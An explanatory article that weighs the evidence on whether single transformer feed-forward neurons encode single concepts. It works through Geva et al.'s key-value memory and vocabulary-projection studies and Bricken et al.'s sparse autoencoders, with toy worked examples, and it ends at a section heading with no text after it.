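# Single feed-forward neurons in transformers as semantic features: the evidence for and against

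## What is a feed-forward neuron, and what would it mean for it to stand for one concept?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current large language models, contains many small units called neurons, each of which turns its input into a single number. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from these numbers, and much of their work assumes that one neuron can represent one concept, such as legal language or the names of capital cities. If that were true, a researcher could read a model's internal state as a list of active concepts and remove a concept by changing one number.

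The search for such neurons is older than transformer language models. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes a parallel in neuroscience. Some cells in the human medial temporal lobe fire for one particular person or object, while many cells in the frontal lobes of macaques respond to several aspects of a task at once. Neuroscientists have argued for decades over whether the single cell or the population is the right thing to study. The same argument about transformers depends on what counts as a neuron and what it takes for one to carry a concept.

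### Tokens and the residual stream

A tokeniser first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with a few hundred entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through alternating attention and feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, while feed-forward layers, which many papers call MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), process each position separately.

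Both kinds of layer add their outputs to the vector rather than replacing it, so the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine its prediction of the next token.

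### The feed-forward layer as a sum

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, a paper that others often cite with the date 2021, write the layer as follows, leaving out its bias terms:

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the vector that enters the layer at one token position. K and V are matrices of learned weights with one row per neuron, and f is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A common choice for f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

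Row i of K is the neuron's key, kᵢ. The layer takes the inner product x·kᵢ, which is large when x points in the direction of the key, and applies f to get the neuron's activation, aᵢ = f(x·kᵢ). Row i of V is the neuron's value, vᵢ. The layer multiplies each value by its neuron's activation and adds up the results:

FF(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer, measured after the nonlinearity and before the output matrix V. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also restricts the word to this sense and uses "unit" or "dimension" for single numbers elsewhere in the model. Other papers use "neuron" more broadly. De Varda and colleagues, for instance, also apply it to coordinates of the residual stream.

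The terms key and value come from an older design, the neural memory, whose equation differs only in f. A neural memory uses softmax for f, which forces the coefficients to add up to one, so a strong match with one key reduces the share of all the others. A feed-forward layer has no such constraint, and hundreds of neurons can be active on the same token. The model that Geva and colleagues studied has a stream of 1,024 dimensions and 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each, or 65,536 in all. In the standard design, feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters.

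### A toy layer with three neurons

A layer with a two-dimensional input and three ReLU neurons is small enough to compute by hand. Let the input be x = (2, 1).

| Neuron | Key | Value | x·k | Activation | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (1, −1) | 2 | 2 | (2, −2) |

The output is (0, 2) + (0, 0) + (2, −2) = (2, 0), and the residual stream at this position moves from (2, 1) to (4, 1). Neither active neuron has a value that points in the direction of the output, so someone who looked at only one of the values would predict the wrong direction.

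Ablation, the standard way to test what a neuron contributes, means setting its activation to zero or to its average. If we set neuron 1 to zero, the output becomes (2, −2). Because the output is a sum, it changes by the neuron's contribution with the sign reversed. We can't tell from the equation for a single layer how the altered stream affects later layers.

A different input, (−0.5, 0.5), gives activations of 0, 1 and 1 and an output of (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), the same as before. Two different sets of active neurons have produced the same output, which is possible because the layer maps three activations to only two output dimensions. Real layers also compress, since they typically have about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A researcher who records only the layer's output therefore cannot, in general, work out which neurons were active.

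### Gated neurons in current models

Most recent open models use a modified layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several "gated" versions in which each neuron has two sets of input weights in place of one. The activation becomes

aᵢ = σ(gᵢ)·uᵢ

where gᵢ is the inner product of x with the neuron's gate weights, uᵢ is the inner product of x with its linear input weights, and σ is a nonlinearity. In the most common version, SwiGLU, σ is the Swish function, which multiplies a number by its own sigmoid and looks like a smoothed ReLU. The rest of the layer stays the same, so the output is still a sum of value vectors weighted by activations. In Shazeer's longest training runs, SwiGLU lowered the prediction error (log-perplexity) from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 at equal size and computation. He offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is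 in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU.

Gating complicates the idea of one concept per neuron because it allows strongly negative activations. Suppose a neuron has gate weights (1, 0) and linear input weights (0, 1). For x = (2, 1), the gate gives Swish(2) ≈ 1.76, and the activation is 1.76 × 1 = 1.76. For x = (2, −1), the gate is the same but the activation is −1.76, so the neuron subtracts its value from the stream instead of adding it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the sign is a matter of convention, because flipping the signs of both the linear input weights and the value leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged.

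*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. That suits a ReLU neuron, but for a gated neuron it leaves out strong negative activations, which may come from quite different text. A claim that a gated neuron encodes one concept should cover both its positive and negative activations. However, Gerstner and Schütze also found many neurons whose gate and linear input weights are nearly perpendicular and still seem to stand for the same concept. This pattern, which they call "double checking", suggests that a neuron with two sets of input weights can still stand for one concept.

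### Why single neurons might be meaningful at all

A vector of activations can be described in infinitely many coordinate systems, and it is not obvious why the one with one coordinate per neuron should match human concepts. The argument that it should is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

In the toy layer, neurons 1 and 2 have the inner products (2, −1), and ReLU turns these into (2, 0). If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, the numbers become roughly (2.12, 0.71). Both are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and rotating back gives (2, −1) again. Neuron 2's activation is now −1 instead of 0, which changes the layer's output from (2, 0) to (1, −1). Rotating the hidden layer before ReLU and back afterwards therefore changes the function the layer computes. This makes the neuron axes special, and training may push meaningful properties of the input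 to line up with them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis. For the same reason, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study that looked for concepts in small groups of neurons, used feed-forward activations as its data.

The layer's output has no axes of this kind. It goes straight into the residual stream, and every later layer applies a matrix to the stream before doing anything else. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting all the matrices to match would therefore leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) did this to a working model, using a normalisation step that treats all directions alike, and the model's error hardly changed.

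Trained models depart a little from this theory. The same study examined coordinates of the stream with values up to 20 times larger than any other, and tentatively attributed them to Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts each weight on its own scale. De Varda and colleagues compared 12 language models and found that coordinates of the stream match across models slightly better than randomly rotated ones do, with an average correlation of 0.27 against 0.25. The best rotation they found gave a much closer match than either. So the stream's axes are only weakly privileged, mostly because of training, whereas the neuron axes are privileged by construction.

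Where a study measures feed-forward activity affects its results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for the components that make a verb agree with its subject. The sets they found were about 100 times smaller with neuron activations than with coordinates of the feed-forward outputs. Earlier comparisons often used the outputs, and a poor result from those is weak evidence about neurons in the strict sense.

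None of this shows that a neuron has one meaning. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but *Toy Models* (Elhage et al.) stresses that it does not guarantee that they will.

### Features, and neurons with one meaning or several

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space. The definition is not settled. *Toy Models* considers three definitions without committing to any, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, uses the word for any representation inside a model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept.

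In the toy layer, activation space has three dimensions, one per neuron. A feature represented by neuron 1 alone has the direction (1, 0, 0). A feature represented equally by neurons 1 and 3 has the direction (0.71, 0, 0.71), and it can't be identified from any single neuron. "One neuron, one concept" is the special case in which a feature's direction lies along one neuron's axis and no other feature uses that axis.

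A monosemantic neuron responds to only one concept, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

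### Four tests for a claim about a neuron

To say "this neuron encodes chess" is to make several claims at once. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others, so it helps to separate four tests.

A neuron is *readable* if the passages that activate it most strongly share a pattern that people can recognise. Researchers check this by collecting the top 20 or so passages and asking a person or another language model what they have in common. The check is easy to run, which is probably why it is so common.

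A neuron is *specific* if its concept is present in the input at all activation levels, not just the highest. To test this, a researcher has to sample weak and moderate activations too, and count how often the concept is present.

A concept is *localised* in a neuron if it is not spread over other neurons. If ten neurons each responded only to chess, each would be readable and specific, but chess would not be localised in any of them, and removing one might have little effect.

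A neuron is *causal* for a concept if changing its activation changes the model's behaviour related to that concept. Ablating a chess neuron should make the model worse at predicting text about chess, and raising its activation should make the model more likely to write about chess. *Understanding AI from the Inside* includes this expectation in its account of what it means for a unit to correspond to a concept. A neuron can respond perfectly to chess and still not be causal if later layers don't use what it adds to the residual stream.

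A neuron can pass the test of readability and fail the test of specificity, as an invented example shows. The neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and its 25 strongest examples all come from commentary on chess games, so it is readable. Over a million tokens of ordinary text, it exceeds 8 on 200 tokens, all in passages about chess. It also activates more weakly, averaging 3, on another 40,000 tokens. Only 800 of these concern chess, and the rest come from recipes, court citations and dates. The neuron fails the test of specificity badly, because about 97 percent of the tokens that activate it have nothing to do with chess, and the strong activations make up less than 2 percent of its total activation. The label "chess neuron" still has some value, since a strong activation reliably indicates chess and moves the stream about three times as far as a weak one, but it describes only a small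 part of what the neuron does.

### Two papers behind one assumption

Papers that treat a neuron as the carrier of a concept often cite Geva and colleagues together with Bricken and colleagues. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), for example, lists the two among different approaches to the feed-forward layer, then analyzes single neurons because this is simpler. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) also cites both in one paragraph, but it cites Geva and colleagues for key-value memories and Bricken and colleagues for a method that addresses polysemantic neurons.

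The second reading fits the papers better. Geva and colleagues tested whether people could find patterns in the inputs that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons. People found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, and the researchers concluded that the layers act as pattern detectors. Bricken and colleagues trained a separate network to extract features from a layer of 512 neurons, then checked how specific selected features were and how they affected the model's output. They concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

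## What did Geva et al. find in the neurons of a language model?

Geva and colleagues tested their conjecture that one half of a neuron, the key, detects a pattern in the text so far, and the other half, the value, holds a prediction about the next word. In their illustration, a key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value puts most of its weight on "while". If neurons work like this, a feed-forward layer is a memory of patterns and their likely continuations. The experiments support the claim about keys much better than the claim about values.

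### What activates a key

Geva et al. studied a model with 247 million parameters. Baevski and Auli had trained it on WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Geva et al. drew their 160 neurons at random, ten from each layer.

For each sampled neuron, Geva et al. computed the activation for every prefix of every sentence in the training data. The sentence "I love dogs" gives three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". They then gave the 25 prefixes that activated the neuron most strongly to a single annotator, a graduate student in language processing. The annotator looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25, described each one, and marked it as shallow (a repeated word or phrase) or semantic (a repeated topic). A prefix could belong to several patterns.

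The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, and an average of 3.6. Between 65 and 80 percent of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. Some of the published examples show how the patterns change with depth.

| Layer | Pattern | One of the prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with "substitutes" | "Two weeks later, he came off the substitutes" |
| 6 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" | "Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base" |
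| 10 | A "part of" relation | "He was also a part of the Indian delegation" |
| 13 | Ends with a time range | "Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until" |
| 16 | Television shows | "From the original NBC daytime version, archived" |

The patterns in layers 1 to 9 were mostly shallow, and the prefixes often shared their last word. In layers 10 to 16 the patterns were more often semantic, and the prefixes had a similar context but not similar wording.

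A second experiment checked this without annotators. The researchers took 1,600 neurons, 100 per layer, and the 50 strongest prefixes for each. They deleted the first token, the last token or a random one, and measured how much the activation changed. Deleting the last token generally mattered more than deleting the first, but its effect was smaller in the upper layers, as one would expect if neurons there respond to a topic spread over the sentence. Because this experiment changes the input, it gives causal evidence about what activates a neuron, but it doesn't test how the neuron affects the output.

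Geva and colleagues' annotation lacks a control. They argued, reasonably, that three of 25 randomly drawn sentences would be unlikely to share a pattern. But they didn't show annotators the strongest prefixes for random directions or for an untrained network, so we don't know how many patterns people would find in those. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) included a randomly initialised network when they re-tested neurons of this kind in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*.

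### The "press" neuron

The paper's appendix prints all 25 prefixes for one neuron in layer 5, with the annotator's labels. The annotator labeled 21 prefixes with a shallow pattern, ending in the word "press", and four with a semantic pattern, a connection to news. Three of those four also end in "press", and the fourth ends in "news". Of the three prefixes with no label, two end in "switched" and one in "video game".

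Of the 21 prefixes that end in "press", about ten use the verb, mostly for a player pressing a button, about ten refer to journalists or a press conference, and one names a wrestling move, the Gorilla press. The annotator gave the news label to only three of the ten about journalism, so another annotator could easily have reported a larger news pattern. At least six of the 25 prefixes are about video games, but the annotator did not record this as a pattern. "Switched" is the list's best evidence that the neuron also responds to something other than "press", but it appears only twice, below the threshold of three.

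This neuron is close to monosemantic if a word form counts as a concept, since it responds to the word "press". If a concept has to be a meaning, the neuron is not monosemantic, because it mixes journalism with pushing buttons.

The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron also doesn't show whether a neuron represents one concept or several. Some patterns are aspects of the same concept. For example, every published prefix for the layer 6 neuron in the table is about the military and ends in "base" or "bases", so the two patterns together describe one narrow concept, mentions of military bases. Other neurons may have unrelated patterns that occur in different prefixes, which would make them polysemantic.

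Geva and colleagues found that a neuron's patterns, 3.6 on average, together covered 65 to 80 percent of its 25 prefixes, or 16 to 20 prefixes. They did not report how often patterns shared prefixes, so we can't tell from these totals how many each pattern covered. It could be about five if the patterns never overlapped, or most of the 25 if they overlapped heavily.

The method can also make the count too high or too low. Recording shallow and semantic patterns separately can split one concept in two, and requiring only three prefixes per pattern lets in small ones. But looking only at the top 25 prefixes misses patterns that activate the neuron more weakly. The figure of 3.6 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of concepts per neuron. Still, it means the paper can't be cited as evidence that each neuron has exactly one.

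### Reading a value as a list of words

A value vector has as many entries as the residual stream, so Geva and colleagues could multiply it by the model's output matrix, E, just as the model does with the final stream. They then converted the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = softmax(vᵢE)

Researchers call this vocabulary projection. The highest-scoring word is the one the value would promote most if the model added the value directly to the final stream. A positive activation multiplies all the scores by the same number, so it changes how peaked the distribution is but not the ranking. A negative activation, which is possible in models with other nonlinearities, reverses the ranking.

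The toy layer from the previous section illustrates the calculation. Its three values were (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). For the input (2, 1), neurons 1 and 3 were active and the layer's output was (2, 0). Suppose the vocabulary has three words, each with its own output vector. A word's score is the inner product of its output vector with either a value or the layer's output.

| Word | Output vector | Neuron 1's value | Neuron 2's value | Neuron 3's value | Layer's output |
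|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| money | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| bank | (1.5, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Neurons 1 and 2 promote "river" most, and neuron 3 promotes "money". The whole layer promotes "bank", which is not the top word of any neuron.

Geva et al. tested whether values predict what follows their keys' patterns. For each neuron, they took the prefix that activated it most strongly and compared the next word in the training text with the value's top word. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5 percent. A uniform random guess from the vocabulary of about 270,000 words would match 0.0004 percent of the time.

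The agreement is almost 9,000 times higher than a uniform guess would give, but that is a weak baseline. "The" makes up roughly one in twenty words of English prose, so a value whose top word was "the" might agree about as often. Even in the best layer, more than 96 percent of neurons fail the test. The test is strict, though, because it counts a value as a failure if it promotes the right kind of word but not the exact one. A less strict measure, the position of the actual next word in the value's ranking, also improved with depth.

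The researchers then picked the 100 values whose top word had the highest probability. Of these, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the value's top word followed at least one of the neuron's 50 strongest prefixes. One value's top word, "part", followed 92 percent of its neuron's 50 prefixes, one of which contained "owing in large part". For another value, which promoted "line", as in "ship of the line", the figure was 84 percent. For a value that promoted "jail", it was only 4 percent. A few neurons seem to store a phrase and its ending, but they come from a group selected for confident predictions, and one match in 50 is weak evidence that a neuron does this.

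The projection assumes that every layer uses the same space as the model's output, which Geva and colleagues called naive. They suggested that lower layers might use a different space, which would explain the lack of agreement there.

### How the neurons combine

In their last set of experiments, Geva et al. studied what happens when many neurons are active together. They ran 4,000 random prefixes from held-out text through the model and found that 10 to 50 percent of a layer's neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000, were active at a time. The number was lowest around layer 10, where semantic patterns also begin to dominate.

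They compared the top word of each layer's output with the top word of every value in that layer. In every layer, the output's top word matched none of them in at least about 68 percent of cases, like "bank" in the toy example. Because a match with any one of 4,096 values was enough, some matches were probably coincidences, and the true share of combined predictions may be higher. When there was a match, the word was a common one such as "the" or "of" in 60 percent of examples, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43 percent. The researchers suggested that single neurons might store very common patterns, which would not need to be combined.

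Each layer then adds its output to a stream that already contains a prediction. For about a third of the examples, the stream's top word in the bottom few layers was already the model's final answer. Most of the time, a feed-forward layer's top word differed from the stream's but did not change it. When the stream's top word did change, the new one was rarely the layer's top word and usually a third word, a compromise between the two. In 100 such cases from the final layer, 66 changes were to a word with a distant meaning and 34 were to a related word, such as from "later" to "earlier".

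A neuron with a clear pattern may therefore have little effect on the next word, because hundreds of other neurons are active and the prediction in the residual stream may have stopped changing many layers earlier.

Of the four tests in the previous section, the study mainly addresses readability. It did not test specificity, because it examined only the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most strongly, out of more than 100 million. It did not test localisation either, because it did not check whether other neurons respond to the same patterns. It also never changed a neuron's activation to see how this affected the model's output, so it has no direct evidence that any neuron is causal for its pattern.

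### The 2022 sequel

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) shifted their focus from the keys to the values. They now asked whether the words a value promotes have something in common, rather than whether it predicts one particular next word.

They called each neuron's contribution to the layer's output a sub-update. Let x be the stream before the layer, e_w the output vector of word w, and mᵢ the activation of neuron i. After the neuron has added its sub-update, the probability of w is proportional to

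exp(e_w·x) · exp(mᵢ e_w·vᵢ)

The neuron therefore multiplies each word's weight by a different factor, before the model scales the probabilities to add up to one. The factor depends on the neuron's activation, which varies with the input, and on a static score, e_w·vᵢ, which is fixed after training. In the toy layer, neuron 1 has an activation of 2 and a static score of 2 for "river", so it multiplies the weight of "river" by e^(2×2), or about 55. Neuron 3 multiplies the same weight by e⁻⁴, which cancels the effect. Together they multiply "river" by 1, "money" by about 7 and "bank" by about 20.

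The formula treats the stream as if the model read it out immediately after the layer. It also leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream in models such as GPT-2. The researchers tested the effect of this omission by normalising the values before projecting them. On average, 64.5 percent of the top 30 words stayed the same.

They then had graduate students annotate 160 value vectors from the model used in the earlier study and 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2, taking ten from each layer. An annotator saw the 30 words that a vector promoted most and looked for concepts that at least four of them shared. One vector in GPT-2, for example, promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers". The task was slow, at 8.5 minutes per vector, because the words came without context and some were rare or incomplete.

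This time, Geva et al. compared the real values with random vectors that had the same mean and spread, and with the outputs of whole layers.

| Share of top words that fitted a concept | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole-layer outputs | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The figures for values and layer outputs leave out groups of stopwords and punctuation. Including these groups would raise the figures for layer outputs to 39.4 and 46 percent but hardly change those for values.

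The comparison with random vectors strengthens the result a good deal. In the random vectors for the Wikipedia model, annotators found no semantic or syntactic concepts, only groups of names, which make up much of the model's vocabulary. For GPT-2, they assigned 4 percent of the random vectors' words to semantic concepts, against 24.9 percent for the model's actual value vectors. These are shares of words, not of neurons, and almost two-thirds of the top words promoted by GPT-2's value vectors fitted no concept. Geva and colleagues thought that annotators had missed some concepts because the task was so hard.

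Each value had an average of 1.5 concepts in the Wikipedia model and 1.1 in GPT-2. These averages are much closer to one per neuron than the 3.6 patterns are, but the two studies counted different things. The 3.6 patterns describe the text that activates a neuron, while the 1.5 concepts describe the words it promotes, and several kinds of text can be followed by the same kind of word. The studies also used different thresholds, and the concept counts are low partly because annotators couldn't group some of the words.

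The labels could also be broad. For one value in layer 6 of the Wikipedia model, the annotator put 24 of the 30 words under "positions/directions". These words include "front", "prior", "north", "upstream" and "posterior", which span space, time, compass points and anatomy, so someone else could count them as one concept or four.

### Promotion, and the toxicity experiment

In the same paper, the researchers tested whether feed-forward layers select a word by raising its score or by lowering the scores of its rivals. They took the ten neurons that contributed most in a layer, measured by activation times the length of the value vector. They then examined the scores these neurons gave to words that rose to the top of the distribution and stayed there, and to words that lost the top position.

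In a 24-layer GPT-2, words that rose to the top position received an average score of 1.3 from the ten neurons, and 8.5 from the strongest. Words that lost the top position received an average of 0.1, which should have been clearly negative if layers worked mainly by suppressing words. Geva et al. concluded that words usually lose the top position because neurons raise other words above them, though they found strong suppression in the last few layers.

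The ten neurons make up 0.24 percent of a layer but typically provided around 5 percent of its total contribution, and more than 10 percent in some layers. Most of the contribution still came from the other 4,000 or so neurons.

If values promote concepts, raising the activation of suitable neurons should change what the model writes. To test this, the researchers searched the projections for words such as "safe" and "thank" and picked ten values by hand in less than five minutes. They fixed the activations of these ten neurons at 3, a high level, and had GPT-2 continue 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. An automatic classifier judged the continuations.

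| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked neurons | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten neurons sampled from those the classifier graded as non-toxic | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing, an earlier method | 37.2% | 23.9 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The hand-picked neurons cut toxic continuations by 47 percent, more than self-debiasing did, but they also raised perplexity more. The ten neurons in the third row are close to a random control because they promoted harmless words but had no theme. They reduced toxicity by only 10 percent, so the large effect depends on which neurons the researchers chose. The researchers needed only the vocabulary projection to choose them.

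The 2021 paper has no causal evidence of this kind. However, the experiment held ten neurons at a high activation at once, regardless of the input. It shows that their value vectors together can push the model towards polite text, but not whether the model uses these neurons for that purpose without intervention, or what any one of them does.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, came closer to testing a single neuron. In the 24-layer GPT-2, they found a value in layer 19 whose top words were mostly swear words, along with "garbage" and "trash". When they subtracted a multiple of this one vector from the stream at the last layer, the average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.305, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

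However, the subtraction happens whether or not the neuron is active, so it tests the direction of the value rather than the neuron's own contribution. Lee and colleagues also trained a toxicity classifier on the stream, and subtracting its direction worked better, lowering the score to 0.245 at a similar perplexity. The value therefore points in a toxic direction but does not contain everything the model represents about toxicity. Hong, Yu and colleagues later used projections to find values tied to particular concepts, and reported that ablating those values removed the associated knowledge (*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, 2025).

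### How much of a neuron the projection can describe

Vocabulary projection has become a standard tool. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists value vectors among the vectors researchers project onto the vocabulary. It says the method's main limitation is the assumption that vectors inside the model share a space with the output vocabulary, which Geva and colleagues called naive.

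Two recent studies measured how far this assumption fails. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer models of GPT-2's size and measured the angle between each layer's output and the model's final prediction. At 90 degrees, a layer contributes nothing directly to the prediction. Feed-forward outputs stayed at about 85 degrees through most of the model and turned towards the prediction only in the last four layers, reaching about 55 degrees. This fits the 2021 result that values in the lower layers do not predict the next word. It is also compatible with annotators finding concepts in values from all layers, because a value can promote a coherent group of words that have little to do with the final answer.

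*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) examined every neuron in three training runs of a 405-million-parameter model, recording which text activated each neuron, how much it moved the scores for the next word, and how it affected neurons in later layers. Only about one neuron in twelve moved the scores by more than a quarter of the gap between the two highest-scoring words, and five in six of those neurons were in the last quarter of the model. In seven neurons out of ten, the contribution pointed against the direction that had activated the neuron and barely moved the scores, but affected neurons in later layers.

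These numbers suggest that only a minority of neurons, most of them near the output, have a key that detects a pattern and a value that promotes its continuation. In the rest, the value mainly affects other neurons, so the list of words it promotes is a poor guide to the neuron's function. A threshold lower than the chosen quarter of the gap would include more neurons, and the models are small by current standards. But the concentration in the last layers agrees with what Geva and colleagues saw in 2021.

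Even where projection works, it describes only a neuron's effect on the output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe neurons from either their strongest inputs or their projected words, then tested whether each description could predict what activates the neuron. For 2,560 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions from inputs passed 85.6 percent of the time and those from projections 71.2 percent. Descriptions from projections generally did better when the test was to recognise text that the model wrote with the neuron turned up. One of their examples is a feature that responds to business competition and promotes words about war. The connection, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", makes sense only when both the feature's inputs and its outputs are described.

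Geva's group no longer treats the single neuron as the natural place to look for one concept. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) credit the 2021 and 2022 papers with progress in identifying neurons that capture coherent concepts, but write that model components are polysemantic "in most cases". Their method splits a neuron's weights into vectors they call vocabulary channels. It searches for a vector close to the original weights whose projection concentrates on a few words, sets those words aside, and repeats the search 50 times.

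They applied the method to 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Removing one channel from a neuron's gate weights brought its activation close to zero on the inputs that matched that channel and left it almost unchanged on other inputs. This result follows partly from how they matched inputs to channels, since they assigned each input to the channel with which it had the largest inner product. The evidence from value vectors depends less on that assignment. They had the model describe a value vector in words, then removed one channel and had the model describe it again. The removed channel's words became 87 to 90 percent less frequent, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent.

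Fifty searches can return up to 50 channels for any neuron, so the number of channels is not a count of the neuron's concepts. Comparing written descriptions better shows what a single label leaves out. For each of 150 Llama neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues combined the channels into a description and compared it with one that an earlier method had built from the neuron's strongest inputs. A language model judged which description better explained why the neuron was active. On inputs ranked from 100th to 500th by activation, it chose the channel-based description in 63 to 69 percent of comparisons.

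## What did Bricken et al. find when they compared neurons with learned features?

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained a second network to find meaningful combinations of neurons, then compared those combinations with the individual neurons. The combinations were far easier to interpret, which is evidence against single neurons as units of meaning.

Bricken et al. chose almost the simplest transformer that has a feed-forward layer. It has one attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer of 512 ReLU neurons, with a 128-dimensional residual stream. They trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. Because no layer follows the feed-forward layer, a neuron affects the output only through the final matrix. Vocabulary projection is therefore nearly exact here, though it is only a rough guide in deep models.

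This model contains the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Anthropic, the AI company behind the research, used this neuron in a public summary to argue that individual neurons have no consistent relationship to a network's behaviour.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its own input. Here the input is a, the list of 512 neuron activations at one token. An encoder turns it into m feature activations, s₁ to sₘ:

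s = ReLU(W(a − b) + c)

A decoder then rebuilds the neuron activations from the features:

â = b + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₘdₘ

W is a learned matrix with one row per feature, and b and c are learned biases. Each dⱼ is a feature's direction, a vector of length one with one entry per neuron. The structure resembles a feed-forward layer, with the rows of W as keys and the directions as values.

Training reduces the following loss, averaged over many tokens:

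‖a − â‖² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ)

The squared error makes the reconstruction accurate, which stops the autoencoder from turning every feature off. The other term, called the L1 penalty, increases with the total activation of the features, so that only a few are active at a time. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could copy the input by giving each neuron its own feature, and we would learn nothing new. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The directions must have length one because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by pairing tiny activations with very long directions.

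Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts: DNA in the direction (1, 0), Hebrew in the direction (0, 1) and Arabic in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Neuron 1 responds to both DNA and Arabic, and neuron 2 to both Hebrew and Arabic, so both are polysemantic. Suppose the neurons' activations are (3, 4). The decoder can rebuild them exactly as 3 units of DNA plus 4 of Hebrew, or as 5 units of Arabic. The feature activations add up to 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so the penalty is lower for Arabic alone.

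The penalty also makes activations systematically too low, which researchers call shrinkage. If λ is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the Arabic feature has an activation of 4.95 instead of 5, because the lower activation reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error.

The example also shows why the encoder needs its own weights. If it used the inner products of (3, 4) with the three directions, it would get 3, 4 and 5, and all three features would be active. Bricken et al. found that features with similar directions had encoder weights that pointed further apart, which helped the autoencoder distinguish those features.

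The researchers collected 8 billion activation vectors and trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. They mostly analyzed one with 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons. During training, they repeatedly looked for features that had stopped activating and reset them to match inputs the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

Bricken et al. avoided stronger algorithms for the same task because these might extract information from the activations that the transformer can't access. They used a single linear step followed by ReLU, which is about as powerful as the transformer's feed-forward layer. The loss contains no information about human concepts or the transformer's predictions, so if a feature's effect on the predictions fits the text that activates it, training did not build in that agreement.

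### The Arabic-script feature

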